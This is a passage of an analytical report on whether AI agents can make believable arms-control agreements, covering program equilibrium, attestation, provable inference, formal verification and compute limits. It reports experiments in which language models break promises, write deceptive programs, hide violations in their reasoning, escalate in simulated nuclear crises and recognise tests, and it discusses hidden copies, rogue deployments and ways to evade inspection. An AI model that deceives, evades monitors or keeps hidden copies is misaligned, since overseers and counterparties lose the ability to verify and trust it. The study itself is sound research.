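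The first is that the program is genuine. B has to know that the code it reads is the code A will run. Otherwise A could show B a peaceful program and run a hostile one without B detecting the switch, which would make transparency worthless. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their model.

The agent must also be unable to change its program later. In the game each agent submits a program once, but a real agent might gain 32 by replacing its program after its rival had disarmed. The company or government behind the agent might also retrain it or shut it down. Preventing this would make the promise more believable, but it would stop people from correcting an agent that had made a foolish commitment. A promise about future income would have to bind the agent's successors as well.

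Finally, the program must control all of the agent's arms. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs only selects the strategies and need not have the authority to carry them out. He assumes that the players do what their programs choose. A program might be able to give up access to a data centre by itself, but people or machines would still have to dismantle missiles. If A had a copy of a hacking tool on a computer that its program didn't control, the program could choose to disarm while A stayed armed.

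B can tolerate some risk that A has hidden arms. If the probability of this is *h*, disarming is worth 50 − 42*h* to B, compared with 40 for staying armed, so B should disarm only if *h* is below about 0.24. The hidden arms are not in A's program, so B can't learn whether *h* is that low by reading it and would still have to search for the arms.

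## Do today's AI agents keep agreements they could break?

Program equilibrium requires agents that can read each other's code and act on what they find. Language models can now read code, write it and negotiate, so researchers have begun to test how such agents behave. No published experiment appears to have had models agree on arms limits and then given them a chance to cheat. The closest evidence comes from simpler games, where models often cooperate when an agreement is enforced but often break it otherwise.

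### Reading and writing programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models read code, using 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code alone whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' class names hidden and 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled, so it must have relied on the code's logic rather than its labels.

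In the earlier disarmament game, B gains by disarming if the chance that A stays armed is below about 24%. B would therefore still gain by disarming if it were wrong about one peaceful-looking program in eight. But the test measured how well models read programs from a library, not programs designed to fool them, and a hostile rival would try to make its program misleading.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the opponent. Each pairing ran ten times, with ten rounds of programming per run, and agents could study the opponent's last program before writing the next. Their behaviour depended on their instructions:

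- Cooperative agents had orders to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone. They mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, sometimes copied its logic, and rarely tried to exploit it.
- Payoff-maximising agents had orders only to score well. They mixed defence and exploitation, depending on the opponent.
- Deceptive agents had orders to mislead the opponent where that helped. They attempted exploitation most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning programs written mainly to mislead.

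The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only moderately to them. When the researchers simulated populations in which higher-scoring types spread, payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

These agents could rewrite their programs after every round, so no program committed an agent for long. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played.

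Glass replaced programs with short written policies. One player either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model reads both players' policies and works out which choice the first player's policy requires. Nine policies were tested in all 81 pairings, including each policy against itself. The winning policy was to share with anyone who would share with it. "Always take" came last, and "always share" came second to last. Two other models, acting as judges, agreed with the original decisions in 96% and 98% of pairings.

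When the winning policy is paired with itself, it runs into the circularity that Löb's theorem resolves for formal programs. The judge chose sharing without a proof. Glass attributes that choice to the judge rather than the policy, so rivals would be taking a risk if they relied on sharing without using the same judge.

Two of the other policies punished each other although both reward cooperation, because one takes from players who share with exploiters and the other protects players who share with everyone. Two AI agents that both sought a treaty could similarly come into conflict over a third agent that had disarmed unconditionally.

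### Promises that nothing enforces

In Glass's tournament the judge applied every policy, so no player could break its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models break their promises. They told each model what it had publicly promised to do in a game and what the other players had promised, then asked what it would actually do. They tested nine models on six games with groups of three to five players. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

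That average combines different kinds of broken promise. When models could break a promise to help themselves without hurting the group, such as by staying away from a bar that was going to be overcrowded, they did so 73% of the time. When they could gain at the group's expense, as in cheating on a disarmament deal, they did so 38% of the time. That rate was higher in games where models could gain from breaking a promise only by hurting the others, and disarmament is probably closer to those games.

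The design may overstate how readily models would break promises in a real negotiation. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models had not chosen them or received anything in return. They also told each model to maximise its own outcome and set no penalty for breaking a promise. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar instructions in a game about international relations. Each model is told that points are the only measure of its nation's performance and that it may act differently from what it has announced. A model that breaks its word under these rules may simply be following instructions. A government could instead tell its agent to honour treaties, but its rival would have to believe that it had given that instruction.

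Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues found this by having another model grade the reasoning in 20,428 cases. A monitor that searched an agent's reasoning for mentions of lying or betrayal would therefore miss many violations.

Comparing agents' plans with their promises might work better. A later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had three models form a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Most deviations from the announcements were already in the private plans, and in the conditions with the most deception, over 90% were. An inspector who could read the plans would have had warning, provided the agents wrote down their real plans.

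The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record on low-stakes promises is weak evidence of how an agent would treat an arms agreement. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and commit nobody, so two agents could agree to the same words while only one considered itself committed. This difference produced a gap in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

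### Agreements with something behind them

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile. It tested six models, playing in every combination, on four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. When the games were played once, recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they used extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Glass cites *CoopEval* as finding that stronger reasoners defect more readily in games played once, but that result comes from earlier studies.

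The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see a partner's past behaviour.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party act for them, and its action depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

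The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' own past partners | 23% | not calculated |
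| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

A contract could solve the disarmament game too. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them disarms, the one that stays armed must pay the other 33. If B disarms, A gets 50 by disarming and 49 by staying armed. If B stays armed, A gets 41 by disarming and 40 by staying armed. The same holds for B, so each agent does better by disarming, whatever the other does.

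But the experimenters' software collected every payment and carried out every mediator's decision. The high scores for contracts and mediation therefore show that models often accept binding agreements and respond sensibly to them, but not that they would keep agreements they could break. A powerful agent that had just won a war might refuse to pay the 33.

Repeated games provide better evidence on that question because they leave players free to cheat. In the disarmament game, an agent that cheats gains 32 once. If the other agent then stays armed for good, the cheater loses 10 in every later round. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts four more rounds on average, so the cheater loses 40, more than it gained. This calculation assumes that the victim can rearm and punish the cheater. An agent that loses everything to the first betrayal cannot, which makes disarmament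 harder than the games these models played.

The results on reputation are discouraging for agreements among many agents. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer with no record. Giving models more information about past behaviour also made them cooperate less. This may be because these models handle long histories badly, and better models might use the same information better.

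Models also fail to cooperate outside abstract games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested models in 1,535 scenarios based on real high-stakes risks, and they missed the best outcome for the group in 39% of them. Changing the rules of the interaction improved outcomes by up to 31%.

### Simulated crises

Early research on language models in military crises used models that are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The 2026 paper concludes that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries used such models. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because escalating without a treaty doesn't show how a model would behave under one.

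The King's College London simulation mentioned earlier is more informative because each model declared an intention every turn and separately chose an action, so the two can be compared. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Tactical nuclear strikes were common, but all-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents made its chosen attacks more severe.

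Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had declared in 72–75% of cases, and Gemini did so in half. Claude did what it had declared 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but only 27% of the time at middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons. At those middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had declared. Its rivals could see this record but did not adapt to it.

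This pattern is worrying for disarmament, since an agent could keep minor agreements for years and then break the one that mattered. But the declarations in the simulation were not agreements, because neither side received anything in exchange for its declaration or could see the other's latest one until both had acted.

The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for them to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded aggression. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A side that conceded lost ground and could not secure a concession in return. The models might have behaved differently if each side could have agreed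 to cut its arms in exchange for cuts by the other.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. In games with one, it won 75% of the time, and its median peak escalation level rose from nuclear posturing to threats of all-out nuclear war. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

A simpler experiment in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect. Pairs of models chose each period whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a player was attacking a peaceful rival, then mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version with four models. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew it would last exactly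 ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, and 60 of those wars began immediately. The models reasoned backwards from the last period. Since each side would attack then, neither had a reason to hold back in the period before, and so on to the start. With three players and no known end, 81% of games ended in war.

Letting two models exchange non-binding messages reduced the share of wars from 65% to 42.5%. According to Chupilkin, the models could read each other's messages only from the next period onwards. Of the 52 wars without messages, 51 began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 wars with messages. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came before either model had read a promise, so reassurance from promises can't explain most of it. Perhaps knowing that they could talk made the models expect cooperation.

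The results after the first period are more encouraging. Across the versions with and without messages, 74 of the 76 games that were peaceful in the first period stayed peaceful to the end. The models could have attacked at any point, so they kept the peace without enforcement. In some games GPT-5 proposed that each side announce an attack one round in advance, like the notice a state gives before leaving a treaty. In others it said that attacking was the better strategy and attacked at once.

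Results varied as much between models as between rules. Claude Sonnet never started a war in the two-player games with no known end, while GPT-5 was at war in 96% of its games across all versions. OpenAI has since released models newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the figures for one generation may not hold for the next. The models also got their goals from a prompt, and those goals lasted only for the session.

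An experiment on disarmament itself would need weapons that agents could secretly keep, inspections that sometimes missed them, and a real chance that a cheated agent could not retaliate. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, with the numbers used earlier, a deal without inspectors holds only if A detects at least 49% of B's failed attempts to rearm. Researchers could test this by raising the detection rate from zero and seeing whether models stop cheating near 49%, stop much earlier, or keep cheating after it no longer benefits them.

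## Can an agent prove that the code it shows is the code it runs?

Binding programs remove the commitment problem only if B can rely on the code A shows it. Before giving up its arms, B would need to know whether A is running that code, whether A can replace it later, whether A has other copies or programs elsewhere, and what the code will do once A would gain by cheating.

If B is wrong about any of these, it may end up disarmed and facing an armed rival. In the earlier disarmament game, B gains by disarming only if the chance of this outcome is below about 24%. If the four doubts are independent and equally large, B has to be more than 93% sure of each point.

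### Is this the real program?

AI agents might make more credible promises than states because an agent could copy itself and let its rival study the copy. When DiGiovanni, Clifton and Martin suggested this in an online article, a reader asked how the rival would know that the copy was genuine. The reply conceded that optimism on this point could be overstated, and that the papers on program games hardly discussed the problem. The article had assumed that very advanced AIs might solve it in ways people can't foresee, but such AIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

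The usual engineering answer is attestation, meaning evidence, usually from tamper-resistant hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. It works roughly like this:

1. B inspects A's program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the program changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different program with the same hash.
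2. When A's machine starts, a protected part of the chip computes the hash of the software it loads and stores the result where that software can't alter it.
3. B sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and the stored hash together, using a secret key that the manufacturer put there. The random number stops A from replaying an old answer.
4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with its own.

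For an AI agent, the hash has to cover the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the standing instructions, and the tools the agent can use. The cooperative and deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment were copies of one model with different instructions, so a hash of the weights alone would have been the same for both.

B also has to trust the chip maker. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the signing key, left a flaw in the design or decided to help A, the signature would prove nothing. This is awkward for states, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and China would have to trust them. A and B could each supply a machine and accept only answers on which both machines agreed, so that neither manufacturer could fake a result alone. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even machines that no one had tampered with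 might disagree. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on industry and universities to develop security features for AI chips, partly so that developers could prove claims about their systems to outsiders.

The guarantee is weakest when A keeps the machine in its own building. Engineers designed attestation mainly to resist attacks by software, and chip makers usually promise much less against someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. Academic researchers have forged attestations from commercial server chips in their laboratories, and a state or a powerful AI agent would have more money and time. B could ask for seals, cameras and visits, or for A to run the program at a neutral site, but this would bring back inspectors and the risk that they learn too much.

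A mathematical proof can remove the need to trust the chip maker. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The commitment fixes the weights without revealing them, so B could check that A's replies all came from the model A committed to.

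Such proofs used to be far too slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that the best earlier methods took thousands of times as much computation as running a model normally. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times for a model with 400 billion parameters, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. At the reported speed, a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) would take about nine seconds to prove, and checking the proof takes about 17 seconds. The overhead is too high to prove everything an agent does, but if only one reply in a thousand concerned arms and needed a proof, the extra computation would be about 7%.

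Checks that need less computation give up some of the secrecy. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's internal activity into a short fingerprint that reveals whether someone has altered the model. The checker has to run the same model to compare fingerprints, so A would have to hand over its weights.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then confirm that a company was using the same model that outsiders had tested. That would answer much of B's first doubt, but the proof covers only the reply, not what A does with it. A could run a peaceful model, prove that every word of the reply came from that model, and let a different program control the weapons.

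### Can A replace it later?

Attestation describes a machine at one moment. If A swaps the program, the next check will return a different hash or no answer, so B can detect the change but not prevent it. Whether detection is enough depends on how fast A can break out of the agreement and what arms B has left. A check every minute might give B time to respond if it still has some arms, but it won't help if B has given them all up.

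A stronger arrangement would prevent the swap. Phones and games consoles already run only software signed by their maker. A treaty machine could require signatures from both A and B, so that either could block a change.

The same rule would make repairs difficult. If someone found a security flaw in A's program, A would need B's permission to fix it, and B might prefer to leave it unfixed. A and B could agree in advance to let a third party approve urgent repairs, but then both would have to trust the third party.

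### Is it the only copy?

Even if B has verified everything about one of A's machines, no number of attestations from that machine can prove that A has no others. FlashProve has the same limitation. Both methods can show that a program ran, but they cannot rule out that a different program also ran.

Agents are easy to hide when they aren't running. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of the one Anthropic used to test FlashProve takes up about 400 GB, which fits on a single small disk. When unplugged, the disk uses no power and sends no messages. Another reader of the article by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Martin pointed out that B might have to keep track of every copy, including offline ones that would start up when triggered later. The copy that B inspected might also be a modified version of a more capable original.

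Honest agents also have a reason to keep spare copies, because a rival with full access to an agent's only copy could destroy the agent. So B can't treat every hidden copy as evidence of bad faith, and a treaty would probably have to allow declared back-ups in some protected place.

The people or companies behind an agent might not know about all its copies. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. A company could therefore declare every agent it knows of and still leave some out.

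Searching is hard even for an organisation that owns the records and wants to find the answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. B's search would be harder because the records would belong to a rival that could decide what to record.

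Suppose B's search finds any given hidden copy 90% of the time. If A hides one copy, B misses it 10% of the time, but if A hides three and the searches are independent, B misses all of them only 0.1% of the time. Hiding many copies is therefore riskier for A than hiding one. A 10% chance of a single hidden copy is within the 24% that B can tolerate in the disarmament game, but it uses up nearly half of that margin before B has considered any other doubt.

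B may not care about a hidden copy that has no computers to run on and no weapons it can reach. The problem of copies is therefore partly one of counting chips and data centres.

### What will it do?

A programmer could write a rule such as "stay disarmed while the rival is disarmed" in a few lines of ordinary code, and an inspector could find those lines and trace what would make the program break the rule. Nobody writes such lines in a neural network, because training sets its behaviour by adjusting billions of weights until the outputs score well. Any rule the network follows is spread across many weights, each of which also affects many other behaviours. The readable code is mostly instructions for doing arithmetic with the weights, and it would look much the same in a peaceful agent as in a treacherous one.

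Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects AI agents to be limited in how well they can read each other, partly because two AIs from different training processes might have little in common, whereas humans share an evolutionary history and evolved to deal with one another. Leskelä compares the problem to understanding *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose 302 neurons biologists have mapped without being able to explain most of what it does. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because biologists have the worm's wiring but lack good measurements of how strong the connections are, while one AI agent could have all of another's weights and run them.

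By running them, B could see what A does in any situation B can think of, but A might cheat only in one that B never tries. Interpretability researchers try to address this by examining what happens inside the network. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering those patterns, but they can't yet explain a large model fully enough to rule out a hidden intention. Leskelä also considers building agents from separate parts that a rival could check one at a time, but doubts that this would be enough, because an agent could put an honest-looking part to dishonest use.

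That leaves behavioural testing, and the best evidence on how much it can detect comes from developers assessing their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects all of a model's behaviour, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. An agent that keeps every agreement except the most important one would have context-dependent misalignment.

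Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. A rival could take little reassurance from an argument that depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, because it weakens as the models improve.

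Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that test recognition weakened the evidence from alignment assessments. METR had already warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that misaligned reasoning could in theory go unnoticed in the tests Anthropic used.

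More tests don't necessarily help. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A would betray it, and A then behaves well in a thousand simulated opportunities. If a treacherous A had a 50% chance of being able to recognise every test, and would otherwise have failed at least one, B should now put the chance of betrayal at about 18%, which is low enough for B to disarm. If a treacherous A had an 80% chance of recognising every test, the figure would be about 26%, which is still too high. Further tests of the same sort would not change either figure.

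An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulation. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the models had been led to believe that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. An agent that behaves aggressively because it thinks nothing is at stake can do real damage, so B can't assume that A will at least be harmless whenever it suspects a test.

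These assessments cover any way a model might cause a catastrophe. A treaty could require a narrower test, such as whether A will ever order a particular data centre to build weapons, which should be easier to carry out. But Anthropic was examining its own models with full access. A rival would have less access, and would be testing an agent whose owners might want it to pass.

### Other ways to make a promise believable

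Leskelä compares ways advanced AI systems might commit themselves, judging each by whether it could express many kinds of promise, work for many kinds of AI, and be affordable.

| Approach | How it might work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents rebuild themselves so that rivals can understand them | It may cost them ability, and an agent could arrange a way to cheat before rebuilding |
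| Arbitrator | A much more capable system judges whether each agent means what it promises | It needs a great deal of computing power and may still be unable to tell |
| Trust networks | Two agents that can't read each other rely on a third that can read both | Such links may exist only by chance |
| Automatic devices | Simple machinery carries out the promise | It copes badly with complicated agreements and unforeseen events |
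| Delegation | An agent hands the decision to another with different incentives | The delegate may be just as hard to read |
| Reputation | Agents keep promises so that others will deal with them later | An agent can be honest until the stakes are high enough to betray everyone |

Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in all of these and thinks agents might combine several. The arbitrator, for instance, is worth building only if the agreements it makes possible save more resources than it takes to run. Commitment may also become easier with time. The first powerful AI systems might be too opaque to make believable promises, but then design more transparent successors because agents that can make deals do better.

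Most of these approaches require somebody to understand an agent's intentions. An automatic device requires them to understand only the device, so it seems more promising while nobody can interpret an agent's weights.

### A small program that controls the arms

A could put its arms under the control of a program simple enough for B to check completely, instead of proving that A itself is trustworthy. The program might unlock a weapons store only if both A and B signed the request. B would then not need to understand A or know how many copies of it existed, provided that neither A nor any copy could reach the arms without going through the program.

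B could check such a program using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, given stated assumptions about the machine it runs on. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about half a working day per line of code.

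Formal verification takes much less work with AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. These properties are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 MB and in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. The proof for seL4 is stronger and closer to what a lock would need, because it showed that the code does what its specification requires.

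The work of proving a small lock correct may never have been the main obstacle. At seL4's rate, verifying a 1,000-line controller would take a little over two person-years, which is trivial compared with the cost of an arms race. Reducing that work matters more for the software around the lock, such as the code that reads signatures and handles network traffic, where a single bug could let A in.

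Rivals also don't need to trust whoever writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if an AI produces nonsense along the way. A could write both the lock and the proof, and B could verify the proof with its own checker.

A proof about source code may not cover the program that runs, because the compiler may have bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about the final x86 machine code of a complete program, which doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Gaps can remain even in careful work such as FlashProve. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't promise that its paper, the protocol it proved correct and the code that runs all match.

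The harder problems lie outside the proof. B has to agree that the specification captures what it cares about, because a valid proof doesn't rule out a way to cheat that the specification omits. The lock also needs genuine hardware, so attestation and physical access matter again, though one small machine is easier to protect than a data centre. The software also can't stop A from bypassing the lock physically, for example by lifting a missile out of its store with a crane.

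The lock's rules also have to be crude. "Open only if both sign" is easy to verify, but it leaves A defenceless if a third party attacks and B refuses to sign. "Open if A is under attack" would fix that, but the lock would need sensors to detect an attack, and no proof about the code can show that the sensors are accurate. Leskelä makes a similar point about automatic nuclear systems, where unusual weather has nearly caused accidental launches.

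### Training a successor together

A and B could also build a new agent and both hand their arms over to it. Leskelä thinks that if several agents of similar ability build such a system together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. Authenticity is then less of a problem, because both sides can record the hash of the finished weights and insist that only that model takes control.

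Agents A and B could check the training as it happened. Each would approve the data and code, contribute to the random numbers, and rerun some of the steps to check the recorded results. If A tampers with 1% of the steps and B reruns 300 chosen at random, B has about a 95% chance of rerunning at least one that A changed. Rounding differences between machines would complicate this, because B would have to allow small discrepancies and A might hide changes among them.

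Rerunning steps would not catch a trick in the data that both sides had approved, since the rerun would reproduce it. If A is much better than B at predicting what training data does to a model, A could propose examples that look harmless but bias the successor in A's favour. The two sides could each supply half the data, but then B would also have to worry about how A's half combined with its own. Joint training works best between agents of about equal skill, but a gap in skill is one reason rivals fear each other.

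Even if the training is honest, neither side could interpret the successor's weights, which would be as opaque as its parents'. Both would have to rely on tests that the successor might recognise as tests. They would share that risk, so neither would gain an obvious advantage if the successor turned out badly. A more modest version would limit what the successor could do. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one negotiation while the other side watches, but whatever enforced the resulting deal would probably need broader abilities and be harder to check.

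The old agents would also remain a danger. A could hand its declared weapons to the successor but keep a copy of itself on a disk, and that copy could run again once enough computing power was available.

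## Can limits on AI weapons and computing power be verified?

Inspectors have to check physical weapons and chips as well as software. An agent's principal may keep other weapons even if the agent's code complies with the agreement, and any hidden copy of the agent needs chips to run on.

### What could an inspector count?

A treaty might limit any of five things.

| What the treaty limits | How visible it is | How fast a cheat could rebuild it | What inspecting it reveals |
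|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons under AI control | The weapon may be easy to see, but the software commanding it is not | Minutes, if only the software has changed | How the weapon works and where it is weak |
| AI chips | Easy to follow from the factory, hard to find once scattered | Years, for a state without advanced chip factories | How much computing power each side has |
| Data centres | The largest are obvious from their size and power use, small ones are not | Months or years, or less with hidden chips | Commercial and military work on the same machines |
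| Large training runs | Only indirectly, through chips, power use and records | Days or weeks, on existing chips | Training methods and data |
| Offensive skill | Only in tests, which an agent may recognise | Minutes, from a hidden copy | The attacks themselves |

Weapons under AI control are hard to count because a missile that waits for a human order looks the same as one that an AI agent can launch by itself. The owner could also change the software after the inspectors left. A limit on the number of missiles is therefore easier to verify than a limit on who commands them.

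Offensive skill is probably the hardest to limit. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately. For example, a model that is good at repairing software is likely to be good at breaking into it.

Chips are more promising because few companies can make them. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, but they would still have to find the ones already sold.

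### Two tests for dual-use technology

Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked two questions about each of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

Verification depends first on how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. This is determined by what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs.

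The second test is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector checking one item will also see much else. In the transparency–security trade-off, the first test determines how much inspection a treaty needs, and the second determines how much harm that inspection does.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements with little or restricted inspection (warships, aircraft) |
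| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites) |

Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors to detect the Soviet Union's violations.

A technology can move from one category to another, as Soviet rockets did. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space rockets. By 1971 American intelligence could tell them apart, because the missiles were in silos while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this difference made the missile limits of the 1970s possible, whereas Vaynman, in earlier work with Coe, gave more credit to better satellites. Both probably mattered, since better satellites help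 only if the missiles and space rockets look different.

By contrast, limits on space weapons were hard to verify. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle would never serve as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

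### Does AI pass the tests?

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that limits on AI can be verified. Any sign that a system has a military purpose would be buried in its code, and AI is likely to become part of so many weapons and products that showing the code would give away other secrets. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they own. AI agents might, for example, agree never to break into each other's nuclear command systems. But a victim could respond only after the damage was done, which may be too late for an agent that has already disarmed.

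*The Manhattan Trap* accepts this conclusion for AI in general but argues that a project to build superintelligence would pass both tests. With present methods, the project would need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI work, and no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping the chips that train such a system separate from those their armed forces use. According to the paper, its case would weaken if developers could train superintelligence on scattered chips or with much less computation.

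The point about size is convincing, but the point about the economy is less so. The companies that train the largest models also sell access to them, often from the same kinds of data centre, and a limit on training would prevent them from developing their next product. An inspector in one of these data centres could also learn a lot about the rest of a country's AI industry.

Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so the data can't settle the question. They do think most of the technologies they excluded would fall in the dead zone. The closest case they included is nuclear technology, where inspectors monitor an ingredient of the weapon.

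A treaty can also avoid the first test by banning large training runs for everyone, civilian or military. Inspectors then need only distinguish training a new model from running an old one. This was feasible with 2025 methods, because chips had to exchange far more data during training than when running a model. However, both sides would give up the civilian benefits of larger models.

*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In its example, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. In the earlier disarmament game, by contrast, each side gained by cheating on a rival that disarmed.

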